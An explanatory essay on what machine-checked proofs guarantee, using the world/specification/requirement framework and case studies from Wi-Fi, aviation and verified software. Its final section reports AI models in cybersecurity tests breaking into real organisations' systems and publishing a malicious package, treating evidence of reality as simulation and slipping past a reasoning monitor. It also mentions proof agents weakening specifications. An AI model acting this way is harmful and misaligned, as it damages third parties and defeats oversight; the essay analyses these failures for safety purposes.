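# Whether formal specifications capture the real-world causes of AI harm

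## What a machine-checked proof establishes and what it assumes

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer system has some stated property. Engineers describe both the system and the property in a formal language, then write a proof that the system as described has the property. A computer program checks each step of the proof. The idea goes back to the 1960s, but for most of the time since then the work was so slow that it was worth doing for only a few kinds of software, mainly operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. In 2026 AI models began to write such proofs in bulk. Some AI researchers want the developers of powerful AI systems to provide a similar mathematical guarantee that those systems will not do serious harm.

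A machine-checked proof is about a formal description. If the description leaves out what would cause the harm, the proof can be correct and the harm can still happen. One short program is enough to introduce the few terms needed to discuss this.

### A spending limit

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a bank account for buying office supplies, and a program between the agent and the bank caps the agent's spending at $500 a day. The program keeps a tally, `spent`, which starts each day at zero.

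```
pay(amount):
    if spent + amount <= 500:
        spent = spent + amount
        send amount to the bank
    else:
        refuse
```

A *formal specification* is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough for a machine to check a proof against it. For a single procedure, it usually consists of a precondition, which must hold when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. In this example, the precondition is that `amount` is not negative and `spent` is at most 500. The postcondition is that `spent` is still at most 500, that it has not fallen, and that the money sent equals the increase in `spent`.

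The proof has two cases. If the test on the first line succeeds, the new tally is `spent + amount`. This is at most 500 because the test succeeded, and it is no smaller than the old tally because the precondition requires that `amount` is not negative. The tally has also risen by exactly the sum sent. If the test fails, no money goes out and the tally stays where it was, which is at most 500 by the precondition. The proof therefore uses both halves of the precondition. If `amount` could be negative, the agent could "pay" minus 200 dollars, lower the tally, and make room for another 200 dollars of real purchases. The proof does not rule that out, since it covers only calls that satisfy the precondition.

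*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, as this argument does. A *proof checker* is a small program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Rocq and Lean are two widely used systems built around a proof checker, a compact core called the kernel. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

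The proof is about a variable called `spent`, but the company wanted the account to lose no more than $500 a day through the agent. Applying the result to the account requires assuming that the agent has no other way to pay, that it never submits a negative amount, that its calls arrive one at a time, and that the bank debits exactly the sums the program sends, on the day it sends them. Each of these is an *environment assumption*, a statement about the system's surroundings that the proof takes as given. Together they make up the *world model*, the mathematical description of those surroundings that a proof uses, including any people it describes. *Validation* is showing that the specification and the world model match what people need and how the world behaves. For the spending cap, that means reading the bank's fee schedule, trying the agent out, and asking the finance department whether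 losing more than $500 a day is really what worries it.

### World, specification, requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave this situation a compact form in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), a paper about how engineers work out what a system is for. They separated statements about how the world is, whatever anyone builds, from statements about how somebody would like it to be. In the notation that later became common, the scheme is

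W, S ⊢ R

W is knowledge of the world. S is the specification of the machine, and it may mention only what the machine can sense or control at its boundary. R is the requirement, the condition people want to bring about, and it may mention anything they care about, including things the machine never touches. The sign ⊢ means that what is on the right follows logically from what is on the left.

For the spending cap, R is the requirement that the agent's purchases never take more than $500 out of the account in a day. S is the requirement that the postcondition holds on every call, with the tally starting at zero. W is the four assumptions. Any money that leaves the account on the agent's behalf goes through `pay`, in the amount sent. Because the tally starts at zero and the calls come one at a time, never with a negative amount, the amounts sent add up to the final tally, which is at most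 $500. So R follows from S and W, and a proof checker would confirm it.

Now suppose the agent runs two tasks in parallel. The tally is 300, and both tasks submit a payment of 200 at the same moment. Each call reads 300 and passes the test, and by the end of the day $700 has left the account. W was false, but the entailment from W and S to R is still valid, because a checker works on the formulas and has no access to the bank.

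Or suppose that every assumption is true, but a fraudulent supplier deceives the agent into paying it $500 on each of twenty working days. The company has lost $10,000, even though R held each day. The problem here is that R poorly expresses what the company feared.

If the assumptions in W contradict each other (one has the bank debiting exact sums, another has it adding a fee to each), any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept the proof. This is one form of *vacuous proof*, a proof that succeeds because its assumptions can never all hold or because the situation it covers never arises. More often, the assumptions are consistent but chosen for convenience. Each assumption added to W makes the proof easier to find but the result weaker, so anyone stuck on a proof is tempted to add another.

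Many published claims of verification also do not cover R. They show that a program meets S, and readers must work out how S relates to anything people care about.

### The same three terms in "guaranteed safe AI"

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed to build AI safety on this pattern. They argue that testing can find faults but cannot rigorously bound the faults it missed. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Their proposed system has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof, which other people can audit, that the AI meets this specification as long as the world model is accurate.

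The correspondence with Zave and Jackson is close, but a "safety specification", despite its name, corresponds to R rather than S because it describes effects in the world. The AI system's own behaviour corresponds to S, the world model is W, and the verifier establishes the ⊢. In formal methods, a safety property is one whose every violation shows up within a finite run. "The program never crashes" qualifies, while "every open file eventually closes" does not. Dalrymple and colleagues say that they use "safety" in the broader sense usual in AI. Someone who reads that a team has "proved a safety property" needs to know which sense the team meant, because many safety properties in the technical sense are unrelated to keeping people safe.

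The guarantee need not be a proof that covers every case. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification or, where even that is out of reach, an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier spends more computation. They allow for several world models at once, or a probability distribution over them. Their definition then sets three conditions:

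1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which should ideally come out of collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it over-approximates them conservatively.

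Over-approximating means letting the model include more behaviour than the world does. In the spending example, W could allow the bank to debit up to 5 per cent more than the program sent. The provable limit would rise from $500 to $525, and the result would hold for any fee within that range. This is good practice where the range is known, but it does not protect against kinds of effect that nobody thought to include.

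A proof checker can help with only the second condition. Whether R is the right requirement (the first) and whether W is complete (the third) are matters of validation. The third is also very demanding, because nothing in the mathematics shows when W omits an effect. For the first, Dalrymple and colleagues give the sample specification that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise in general, though theoretical proposals for both exist. Whether anyone could meet all three conditions for an AI system deployed in society is disputed.

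### One theorem, clause by clause

No one has yet proved a theorem that ambitious. The recent theorems are about software, and the best way to learn to read a claim of verification is to examine one of them closely. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The company's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a formal-methods firm, produced the proofs, which the AI model Claude wrote. The libraries are ordinary software that does things like parse files and decompress data.

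Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. For each library, the developers maintain one or more fuzz harnesses, short programs that take a string of bytes and feed it to some of the library's functions. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe turning 239 of these harnesses, or "entry points", into theorems. A tool compiled each harness and its library into one executable file. A second step mechanically combined that file with a formal description of the processor and operating system, and with the property that the program never crashes. Nobody wrote any part of the resulting specification by hand. Claude then searched for a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel checked it.

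In outline, each theorem has this form:

for every input *i* smaller than 64 MB, and every modelled environment *e*, running the executable *B* on *i* in *e* ends in a normal exit.

The property "ends in a normal exit" means that the program terminates without a memory-safety violation (such as reading beyond the end of a block of memory) or a failed assertion. The team compiled the C and C++ code with sanitizers, instrumentation that turns invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes, so the property also rules out faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. Some harnesses make further checks, such as compressing data, decompressing it and asserting that the result matches the original. For such a harness, the theorem also establishes that the round trip recovers the original data.

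The proof covers every input smaller than 64 MB, and no fuzzer could run even a tiny fraction of those. Lim and colleagues report that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. The limit is a parameter, so the team could raise it, regenerate the specification and prove the theorem again, but the guarantee does not currently cover a 65 MB file.

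*B* is a specific file of machine code for RISC-V, a processor architecture with a clean published definition. Most laptops and servers run x86 or ARM chips, so their copy of the library is a different file from a different compilation. To apply the theorem to that copy, a user has to assume that the other build introduced no errors. Such proofs may not stay limited to RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering a Linux process that runs an entire 64-bit x86 program, the first of its kind as far as the team knew. Leip's reason for verifying machine code rather than the more readable source is that a proof about the binary does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

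Patches further complicate *B*. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library, and the pipeline generated a new specification for the patched version. The resulting theorem applies to a user's copy of the library only if the user has installed the patch. To keep Claude from rewriting programs so that they trivially could not crash, the team penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

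"Every modelled environment" covers every memory layout and every operating system response that the model contains. The model describes a single-threaded program on Linux, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the program has a fixed memory budget. The proof therefore doesn't cover two threads calling the library at once, just as the proof about the spending cap didn't cover two simultaneous payments.

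Smith (2026) gives the total length of the proofs in its title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the size at about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or some 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read proofs this long or needs to, but people do have to examine the *trusted computing base*, the parts whose failure would undermine the result without the checker detecting it. Lim and colleagues list three: the harness and the theorem statement, which must capture the intended notion of correctness; the formal models of RISC-V and of Linux processes, which must match real chips and systems; and the Rocq checker, along with the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on.

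The checker is the least worrying of these, but it can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying an invalid proof of the theorem, only a few lines long, as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next release candidate. Guarding against such bugs requires an up-to-date checker and preferably a second, independent one. Many people look for checker bugs, and a single fix removes a bug for everyone, but neither is true of errors in a theorem statement.

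### What the theorem leaves out about use and harm

Lim and colleagues built a small example to show how much a harness can differ from the library it exercises. Their C library has three functions, which open, read from and close a stream of data. The harness opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the stream. The read function mistakenly limits each request to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. The two lengths are the same on a first read, so the harness cannot crash, and the theorem is true and provable. But programs normally read in chunks, and one that reads a 64-byte stream in two requests of 40 bytes will receive 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data on the second request.

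The example is invented, but it shows that the gap comes from the method. It does not show how many of the 123 libraries hide a fault like this. People write fuzz harnesses to drive a library fast with random bytes, so the harnesses typically fix one order of calls in one setting. In the terms used for the spending cap, the harness is an environment assumption that the world contains a single client, which behaves as the harness does. Lim and colleagues propose to replace it with a "verification harness" that decodes its input into any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every well-behaved client. Because these proofs are harder, they have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. Somebody must also decide which sequences are legal. A harness that called the functions in any order would read from closed streams and crash through the client's fault, which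 would falsify the theorem without exposing a bug in the library.

None of this refutes Anthropic's result. As EconoTimes puts it, the guarantee covers specified entry points under specified conditions and does not establish that the libraries have no other bugs. The claim becomes broader as it reaches readers. The theorems are about 239 harnesses, but Smith's full headline describes Claude as verifying 123 libraries, and someone choosing a library will be inclined to shorten that to "verified".

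The theorem is even further from establishing anything about harm. A parser can exit normally after dropping a minus sign or passing its output to a program that should never have received it, and the theorem covers such errors only if the harness contains an assertion about them. There is no R about anyone's money, health or privacy. Adding one would require a world model that connects the library to the systems around it and those systems to people. The theorem would then be one useful premise among many. It would rule out a class of faults that attackers exploit, which contributes to security but falls far short of establishing safety.

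### What the seL4 team takes as given

The seL4 project shows how to be candid about W. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other, and it has about 8,700 lines of C. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that this code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, which is a richer property than not crashing. The seL4 team also publishes a plain-language list of its assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, and they differ greatly in kind.

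Some assumptions concern code that the proof does not cover. The kernel contains about 340 lines of ARM assembly, which the team assumes is correct, and about 1,200 lines of boot code, which run before the proof begins to apply. People have reviewed both parts by hand. The proof also used to assume that the compiler was correct, but on some architectures this is no longer necessary because an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output.

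The hardware assumption is different because no further proof about the kernel would remove it. The proof assumes that the chip works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it stays within its operating conditions. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the theorem's predictions do not apply.

With virtual memory, the kernel's own access to memory depends on conditions that the seL4 team had to identify for itself. The team proved that the kernel meets each condition on its list, but the proof assistant could not check whether the list was complete. The page acknowledges that readers have to trust the team on this. Dalrymple and colleagues' third condition, that a world model cover all relevant effects, raises the same problem on a much larger scale, because it involves the whole of society rather than a memory unit.

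The seL4 proof assumes that devices using DMA, which lets them write to memory without going through the processor, are absent or do not misbehave. Anyone who deploys seL4 with a DMA device must therefore verify its driver as well. Skipping this step leaves the machine unprotected, even though the proof is still valid.

The last entry concerns the proof that secrets do not leak, which assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which they could. The team writes, "We know this not to be the case." Timing is the obvious gap, since an attacker can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. Because the team knows the assumption is false, it is right to claim only that secrets do not leak through the channels visible in the model.

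The team separates these from two more basic assumptions, that higher-order logic is consistent and that the prover is correct on this particular proof. It considers both very unlikely to fail. It advises, "If you are worried about the proof, be worried about the assumptions," meaning the ones about assembly, hardware and devices.

Every item on the list is about machines, and the environment in the Anthropic and Theorem result also consists of machines. Both teams could describe their environments with some confidence because manuals document how chips behave. The environment of an AI system that advises patients or moves money includes people, whose behavior isn't documented in this way.

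### Cheap proofs and expensive assumptions

For decades this was a question for specialists, because proofs were scarce. Lim and colleagues cite figures of about two person-years to build seL4 and twenty to verify it. EconoTimes reports that the 239 proofs of October 2026 took a few weeks. Proof in mathematics has sped up in the same way. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard observed that the proof makes no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. That is possible because the theorem is about whole numbers and so doesn't need W, which is always needed for software in use.

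*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Readers have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and a formal description of the processor. One trusted line for every 250 lines of proof is an excellent ratio, but the trusted lines are still three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code, and the Lean kernel cannot certify that they mean what readers hope they mean.

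Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their example is a queue shared by several parts of a program. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program ever blocks another. Someone also has to decide whether to assume that memory can run out. Tolmach and Klaus say that a checker doesn't establish whether the model represents the implementation or whether the specification captures what people want. Lim and colleagues reach much the same view from fuzzing. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but still draws little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally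 verified", because people mean so many different things by it.

Who writes the specification therefore matters more than who writes the proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Anthropic and Theorem dealt with this by generating each specification mechanically from an existing test, which made the specification as narrow as the test. At Google DeepMind, an agent drafted the specifications under human guidance, and the system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved version, so the safeguard depends on the approver's judgment. The arrangement that takes the least work is to let one model write the description of the system, the specification and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus warn that if nobody reviews the description and the specification, both can be wrong without the proof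 revealing it.

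## How a valid proof misses a cause of harm

Mistakes of this kind are much older than AI-written proofs, and a few are documented in enough detail to show where the gap was. In terms of W, S and R, the gap can arise in four ways. The world model W may omit something that matters, or it may contain a false statement. The code that connects a verified program to its surroundings may not behave as the proof assumes. Or the specification may contain an error, so that a proof would be about the wrong function.

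Two of the cases below do not involve a finished proof. One concerns ordinary control logic in an aircraft, and the other concerns a network setting in a test of AI models. In both, people relied on a valid inference from W to R with a false premise.

### A key installed twice

When a phone or laptop joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages, called the 4-way handshake, with the access point (in most homes, the router). Both devices already hold the same secret, usually derived from the network password. The handshake lets each confirm that the other holds it and produces a new session key for encrypting their traffic. The design dates from 2003 and forms the core of WPA2, the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks came to use.

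*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) formally proved that the handshake was correct. Other researchers proved the security of CCMP, the protocol that most networks use to encrypt data with the session key. For more than a decade nobody found a serious flaw in either. Then *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) presented KRACK, an attack that can decrypt traffic on networks that use both.

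CCMP encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which it computes from the session key and a packet number called a nonce. The nonce starts at zero when the device installs the key, and it goes up by one with every packet. If the same key and nonce ever occur together twice, the same stream *k* encrypts two different packets, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Writing ⊕ for the operation that combines two strings bit by bit, the attacker sees

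c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, and therefore c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

The stream has cancelled out, so an attacker who knows or can guess one packet can read the other. CCMP is therefore secure only if no nonce repeats under the same key.

After a device receives message 3 of the handshake, it replies with message 4 and installs the session key. Radio messages sometimes get lost, so the access point resends message 3 if message 4 does not arrive. The device then installs the same key again and resets the nonce to zero. An attacker between the device and the access point can cause this by blocking message 4.

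Everything the handshake proof established is still true during the attack. The session key stays secret, and nobody can impersonate either device in the handshake. Vanhoef says the problem is that the proofs left out when a device should install the key it has negotiated. A model with no installation step cannot represent a device installing the same key twice, which is what happens in the attack.

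The consequences varied with the encryption protocol and the device. With CCMP, an attacker could decrypt and replay packets, which was enough to hijack an unencrypted web connection and insert malicious content. With TKIP and GCMP, the attacker could also forge packets. The attack was most severe against Linux and Android devices. Their Wi-Fi software cleared the key from memory after installing it, apparently because of a remark in the Wi-Fi standard, so the second installation put in a key of all zeros. The main version of the attack didn't work on Windows and iOS because they ignored repeated copies of message 3. The standard required devices to accept those copies, so a compliance test would have marked this behavior as a defect.

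Comparing the two proofs could have revealed the gap. The encryption protocol requires that nonces never repeat under one key. The handshake proof guarantees that the key is secret and that both parties are genuine, but this does not prevent nonces from repeating. The standard also contained a clue. Its original text described how to process the handshake messages but not when. A later amendment specified the timing with a diagram of the device's states, in which a repeated message 3 leads straight back to the step that installs the key.

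*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) eventually provided the missing model, which covers retransmission, key installation, a power-saving sleep mode and the encryption layer. Models of this type usually assume that encryption is perfect, but this one lets the attacker exploit a repeated nonce. The KRACK attacks appear in the model when it includes no countermeasures. The automated prover Tamarin shows that, with certain countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both parties.

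That work was needed because informal reasoning about the repairs had already failed. Vanhoef and his co-author Frank Piessens had proposed countermeasures in 2017, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers bypassed both.

A proof checker would not have caught this problem, because the attack does not contradict any step of the 2005 argument. Cremers and colleagues do describe that work as "proof sketches", which suggests less rigour than a machine-checked proof.

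### Landing on one wheel

The Wi-Fi model lacked a variable it needed. At Warsaw in 1993, an aircraft's control logic had suitable variables but relied on a false assumption about what they meant. The case involved specified logic, not a machine-checked proof, but it is relevant because the system met a specification that was inadequate for the situation.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger.

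An A320 has three means of slowing down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the aircraft onto its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forward, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could bring the aircraft down, so the control logic blocks them until the aircraft has landed. It has to infer this from sensors. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the rule. Once the crew has selected the spoilers, they extend if

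(load_left ≥ 6300 kg and load_right ≥ 6300 kg) or (speed_left > 72 knots and speed_right > 72 knots)

where the loads are those on the shock absorbers of the two main landing gears, and the speeds are those of their wheels. The reversers require the load condition and have no alternative.

This rule is S. The requirement R is that the crew can use the spoilers and reversers when the aircraft is on the runway, and only then. R follows from S only if W contains an environment assumption linking the sensors to the runway, and that assumption has two halves:

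1. If the sensor condition holds, the aircraft is on the runway.
2. If the aircraft is on the runway, the sensor condition holds.

The first half protects the aircraft in flight. The second half failed at Warsaw.

Pilots on earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind near the ground, so the crew came in about 20 knots fast, as the airline's manual allowed. They banked to the right to counter a crosswind, but a weather front was crossing the airport and the wind had become a strong tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The logic did not release the spoilers and reversers until the left wheels touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The wheel brakes, which needed the wheels to be spinning, began to work about four seconds after that. The crew could not override the lock-out, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

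Two loads of 6,300 kg add up to more than a fifth of the aircraft's 58 tonnes, so the load condition could not hold while the wings still carried four-fifths of the weight. Wings carry a lot of weight at high speed. The alternative condition, wheel speed, was of little use in the same circumstances because it required both sets of wheels to be turning, and a wheel in the air has nothing to turn it. The *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* include the finding that the aircraft was aquaplaning, with its tyres riding on a film of water, probably from the start of its roll. A tyre that cannot grip the runway also spins up slowly. A fast landing on a wet runway therefore undermines both conditions, even though they look like backups for each other.

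The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation named the crew's decisions as the cause of the crash, and listed the design of the braking logic as one of the things that affected their actions. It noted that the crew could still have abandoned the landing and climbed away. How much the logic mattered is open to argument. The aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more to stop, and it had covered 755 metres between the first contact and the release of the spoilers, but the commission calculated that excess speed lengthened the roll by about 40 per cent.

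Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, later rewrote the crew manual's description of the braking system in a formal notation for states and transitions. He reports that this helped identify ambiguities and omissions. Such an exercise is worth doing before an accident, but it only checks the text. Someone had to think of a landing in which an aircraft is on the runway without much weight on one side to discover that the second half of the assumption was false. Pilots and flight-test records are better sources for this than the manual. The commission also asked Airbus to consider letting crews deploy the spoilers and reversers in an emergency whatever the sensors indicated, which would help them slow the aircraft when the assumption fails.

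### Bugs around the verified code

Even a program with a sound world model has to reach the network and the disk, often through code that nobody has verified. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) investigated how much this matters in three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on a group of servers that must keep their copies of the same data consistent. The team read the code and the specifications, tested the systems while deliberately disrupting their network and disk, and found 16 bugs.

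| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code linking the verified part to the operating system) | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from small misunderstandings of what an operating system guarantees. Verdi's server treated the result of one network call as a client's whole request, but networks can deliver a request in pieces, and a partial request crashed the server. Verdi also deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's algorithm requires a reliable network, but its shim layer used UDP, a protocol that may drop or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update on top of a newer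 one. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, even though these systems are designed to keep running when something fails.

One of the 11 bugs came from a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. The function built a list of the entries that a lagging server had missed, and it ran out of stack memory when the server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use. As in the Wi-Fi case, a state variable was missing, and here the omission showed up at the boundary between the code and the machine.

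The most surprising bugs are in the tools. IronFleet's distribution included mismatched libraries that crashed its prover. The build program read the first status message, which reported no errors, and missed the later one about the crash. It therefore accepted any program as verified, even one that asserted something false, though the verifier's reasoning core was not at fault.

Experts disagree about whether one omission from IronFleet's specification is a bug. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. They had expected the specification to guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once. IronFleet's developers replied that, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not include this guarantee, and that they knew about the omission. They added a code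 comment saying so. For someone building on IronFleet, the disagreement matters more than who was right, because two groups of experts expected different guarantees from the same specification.

The study is also good evidence in favour of verification. The team spent more than eight months lookingiteratively for bugs, including specifically in the verified protocols, and found none in those protocols. A sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger and have many users, but they explain the pattern convincingly. A fault survives in verified code only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier misses it, while in the shim layer the programmer's mistake is enough.

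As a remedy, they built a toolkit to test the boundary. It duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes, returns spurious errors and checks that the verifier rejects false claims. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it around those bugs, so this figure does not estimate how many new ones it would find. The three systems were also research prototypes. But the components at fault were small, typically a few hundred lines, so testing them this way takes little work compared with the proof. Verifying a whole executable, as Anthropic and Theorem did in October 2026, moves the boundary out to the operating system but does not remove it.

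### A wrong constant in the specification

ML-KEM is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. The US standard FIPS 203 defines it. The company Cryspen publishes an implementation in its libcrux library, which it promotes as formally verified. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, published by the company Symbolic Software in February 2026, reports errors in the formal specification.

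One of these errors is simple enough to follow in full. ML-KEM saves space by compressing numbers to *d* bits and later decompressing them. The standard defines decompression as 3329*y* / 2^*d*, rounded to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor first and then discard the remainder. Here the divisor is 2^*d*, so half of it is 2^(*d*−1). With ⌊ ⌋ for discarding the remainder, the two versions are:

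- Standard: ⌊(3329*y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋
- libcrux specification: ⌊(3329*y* + 1664) / 2^*d*⌋

The number 1664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3329. It appears in the compression function directly above, and somebody evidently reused it for decompression. Decompressing zero should give zero, but with *d* = 1 the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software states that the two formulas disagree on every input for *d* equal to 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11. This is a slight exaggeration, since with *d* = 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs. The error had been in the file since its first version in August 2024.

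The specification was wrong, but the code that people run was correct, so the error did not put any user's data at risk. The proof that should have connected the specification to the code had never run. The build configuration listed the relevant module as "admitted", which means the tools accept its proofs without checking them, yet the project's status page marked the module as verified.

The code and the specification give different answers for an input of zero, so a genuine attempt at the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software is therefore not quite right to argue that even completed proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. It is more dangerous when the code and the specification contain the same mistake, because then the proof succeeds. This can easily happen if one person, or one AI model, derives both from the same misreading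 of a standard.

Cryspen's account differs, though it is quoted here from an article by its critic, Symbolic Software. A week earlier, Symbolic Software had published five other vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Cryspen responded with a post on the strengths and limits of formal verification. It wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," and said it would be very interested to hear of any that verification should have caught. It attributed one of the earlier faults to a fallback for a platform-specific function and another to an unverified wrapper around verified code. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen had also accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted the same fixes a few days later.

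Cryspen's quoted statement is about the earlier vulnerabilities, not the decompression constant. The wrong constant is in the specification and did not change what the library computes, so a reader can accept both that the verified code had no known bug and that its specification was wrong. The status page is harder to defend if the critic read the build files correctly, because a user who saw "verified" there would reasonably have assumed that a proof checker had accepted a proof.

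Either of two simple checks would have found the error. One is to run the specification on a few inputs with known answers, starting with zero, and the other is to run every proof in the project with nothing accepted without proof. Symbolic Software found no automated process in the repository that ever turned on checking for the slowest proofs. One of those proofs contained the false claim that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into a single bit.

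### A sealed test network with an open connection

In 2026, an assumption about isolation failed in a similar way during tests of AI models, though no proof was involved. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well the company's Claude models could attack computer systems. In each exercise, a model had to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environments.

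Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It found a fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. In the most damaging one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour.

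The safety of these exercises rested on a short argument:

- W: no machine in the test network can reach a machine outside it.
- R: nothing the model does in the test affects a machine outside the network.

R follows from W whatever the model does, so there is no need for an S describing the model's behaviour. This is the main appeal of isolation, because nobody knows how to write a complete specification of what a language model will do. It also explains why Anthropic could think it acceptable to run the tests without the safeguards that normally block misuse. But W was false while the connection was open, so the argument provided no assurance about these runs. A more elaborate guarantee that assumed isolation would also have provided none, even if it were mathematically sound.

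Assuming that the model will stop once it sees that its target is real is not a reliable second line of defence. Anthropic's first report gave this assumption some support. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently believed what the prompt told them. In September, Anthropic revised that judgement, concluding that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. When the researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models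 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

Anthropic tested one type of monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. After reading the reasoning, the monitor also concluded that the environment was simulated. As with the two sensor conditions at Warsaw, a single circumstance could make both the safeguard and its backup fail. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in later tests.

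Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is compatible with its criticism of the models, because their behaviour made the harm likely once the open connection had made it possible.

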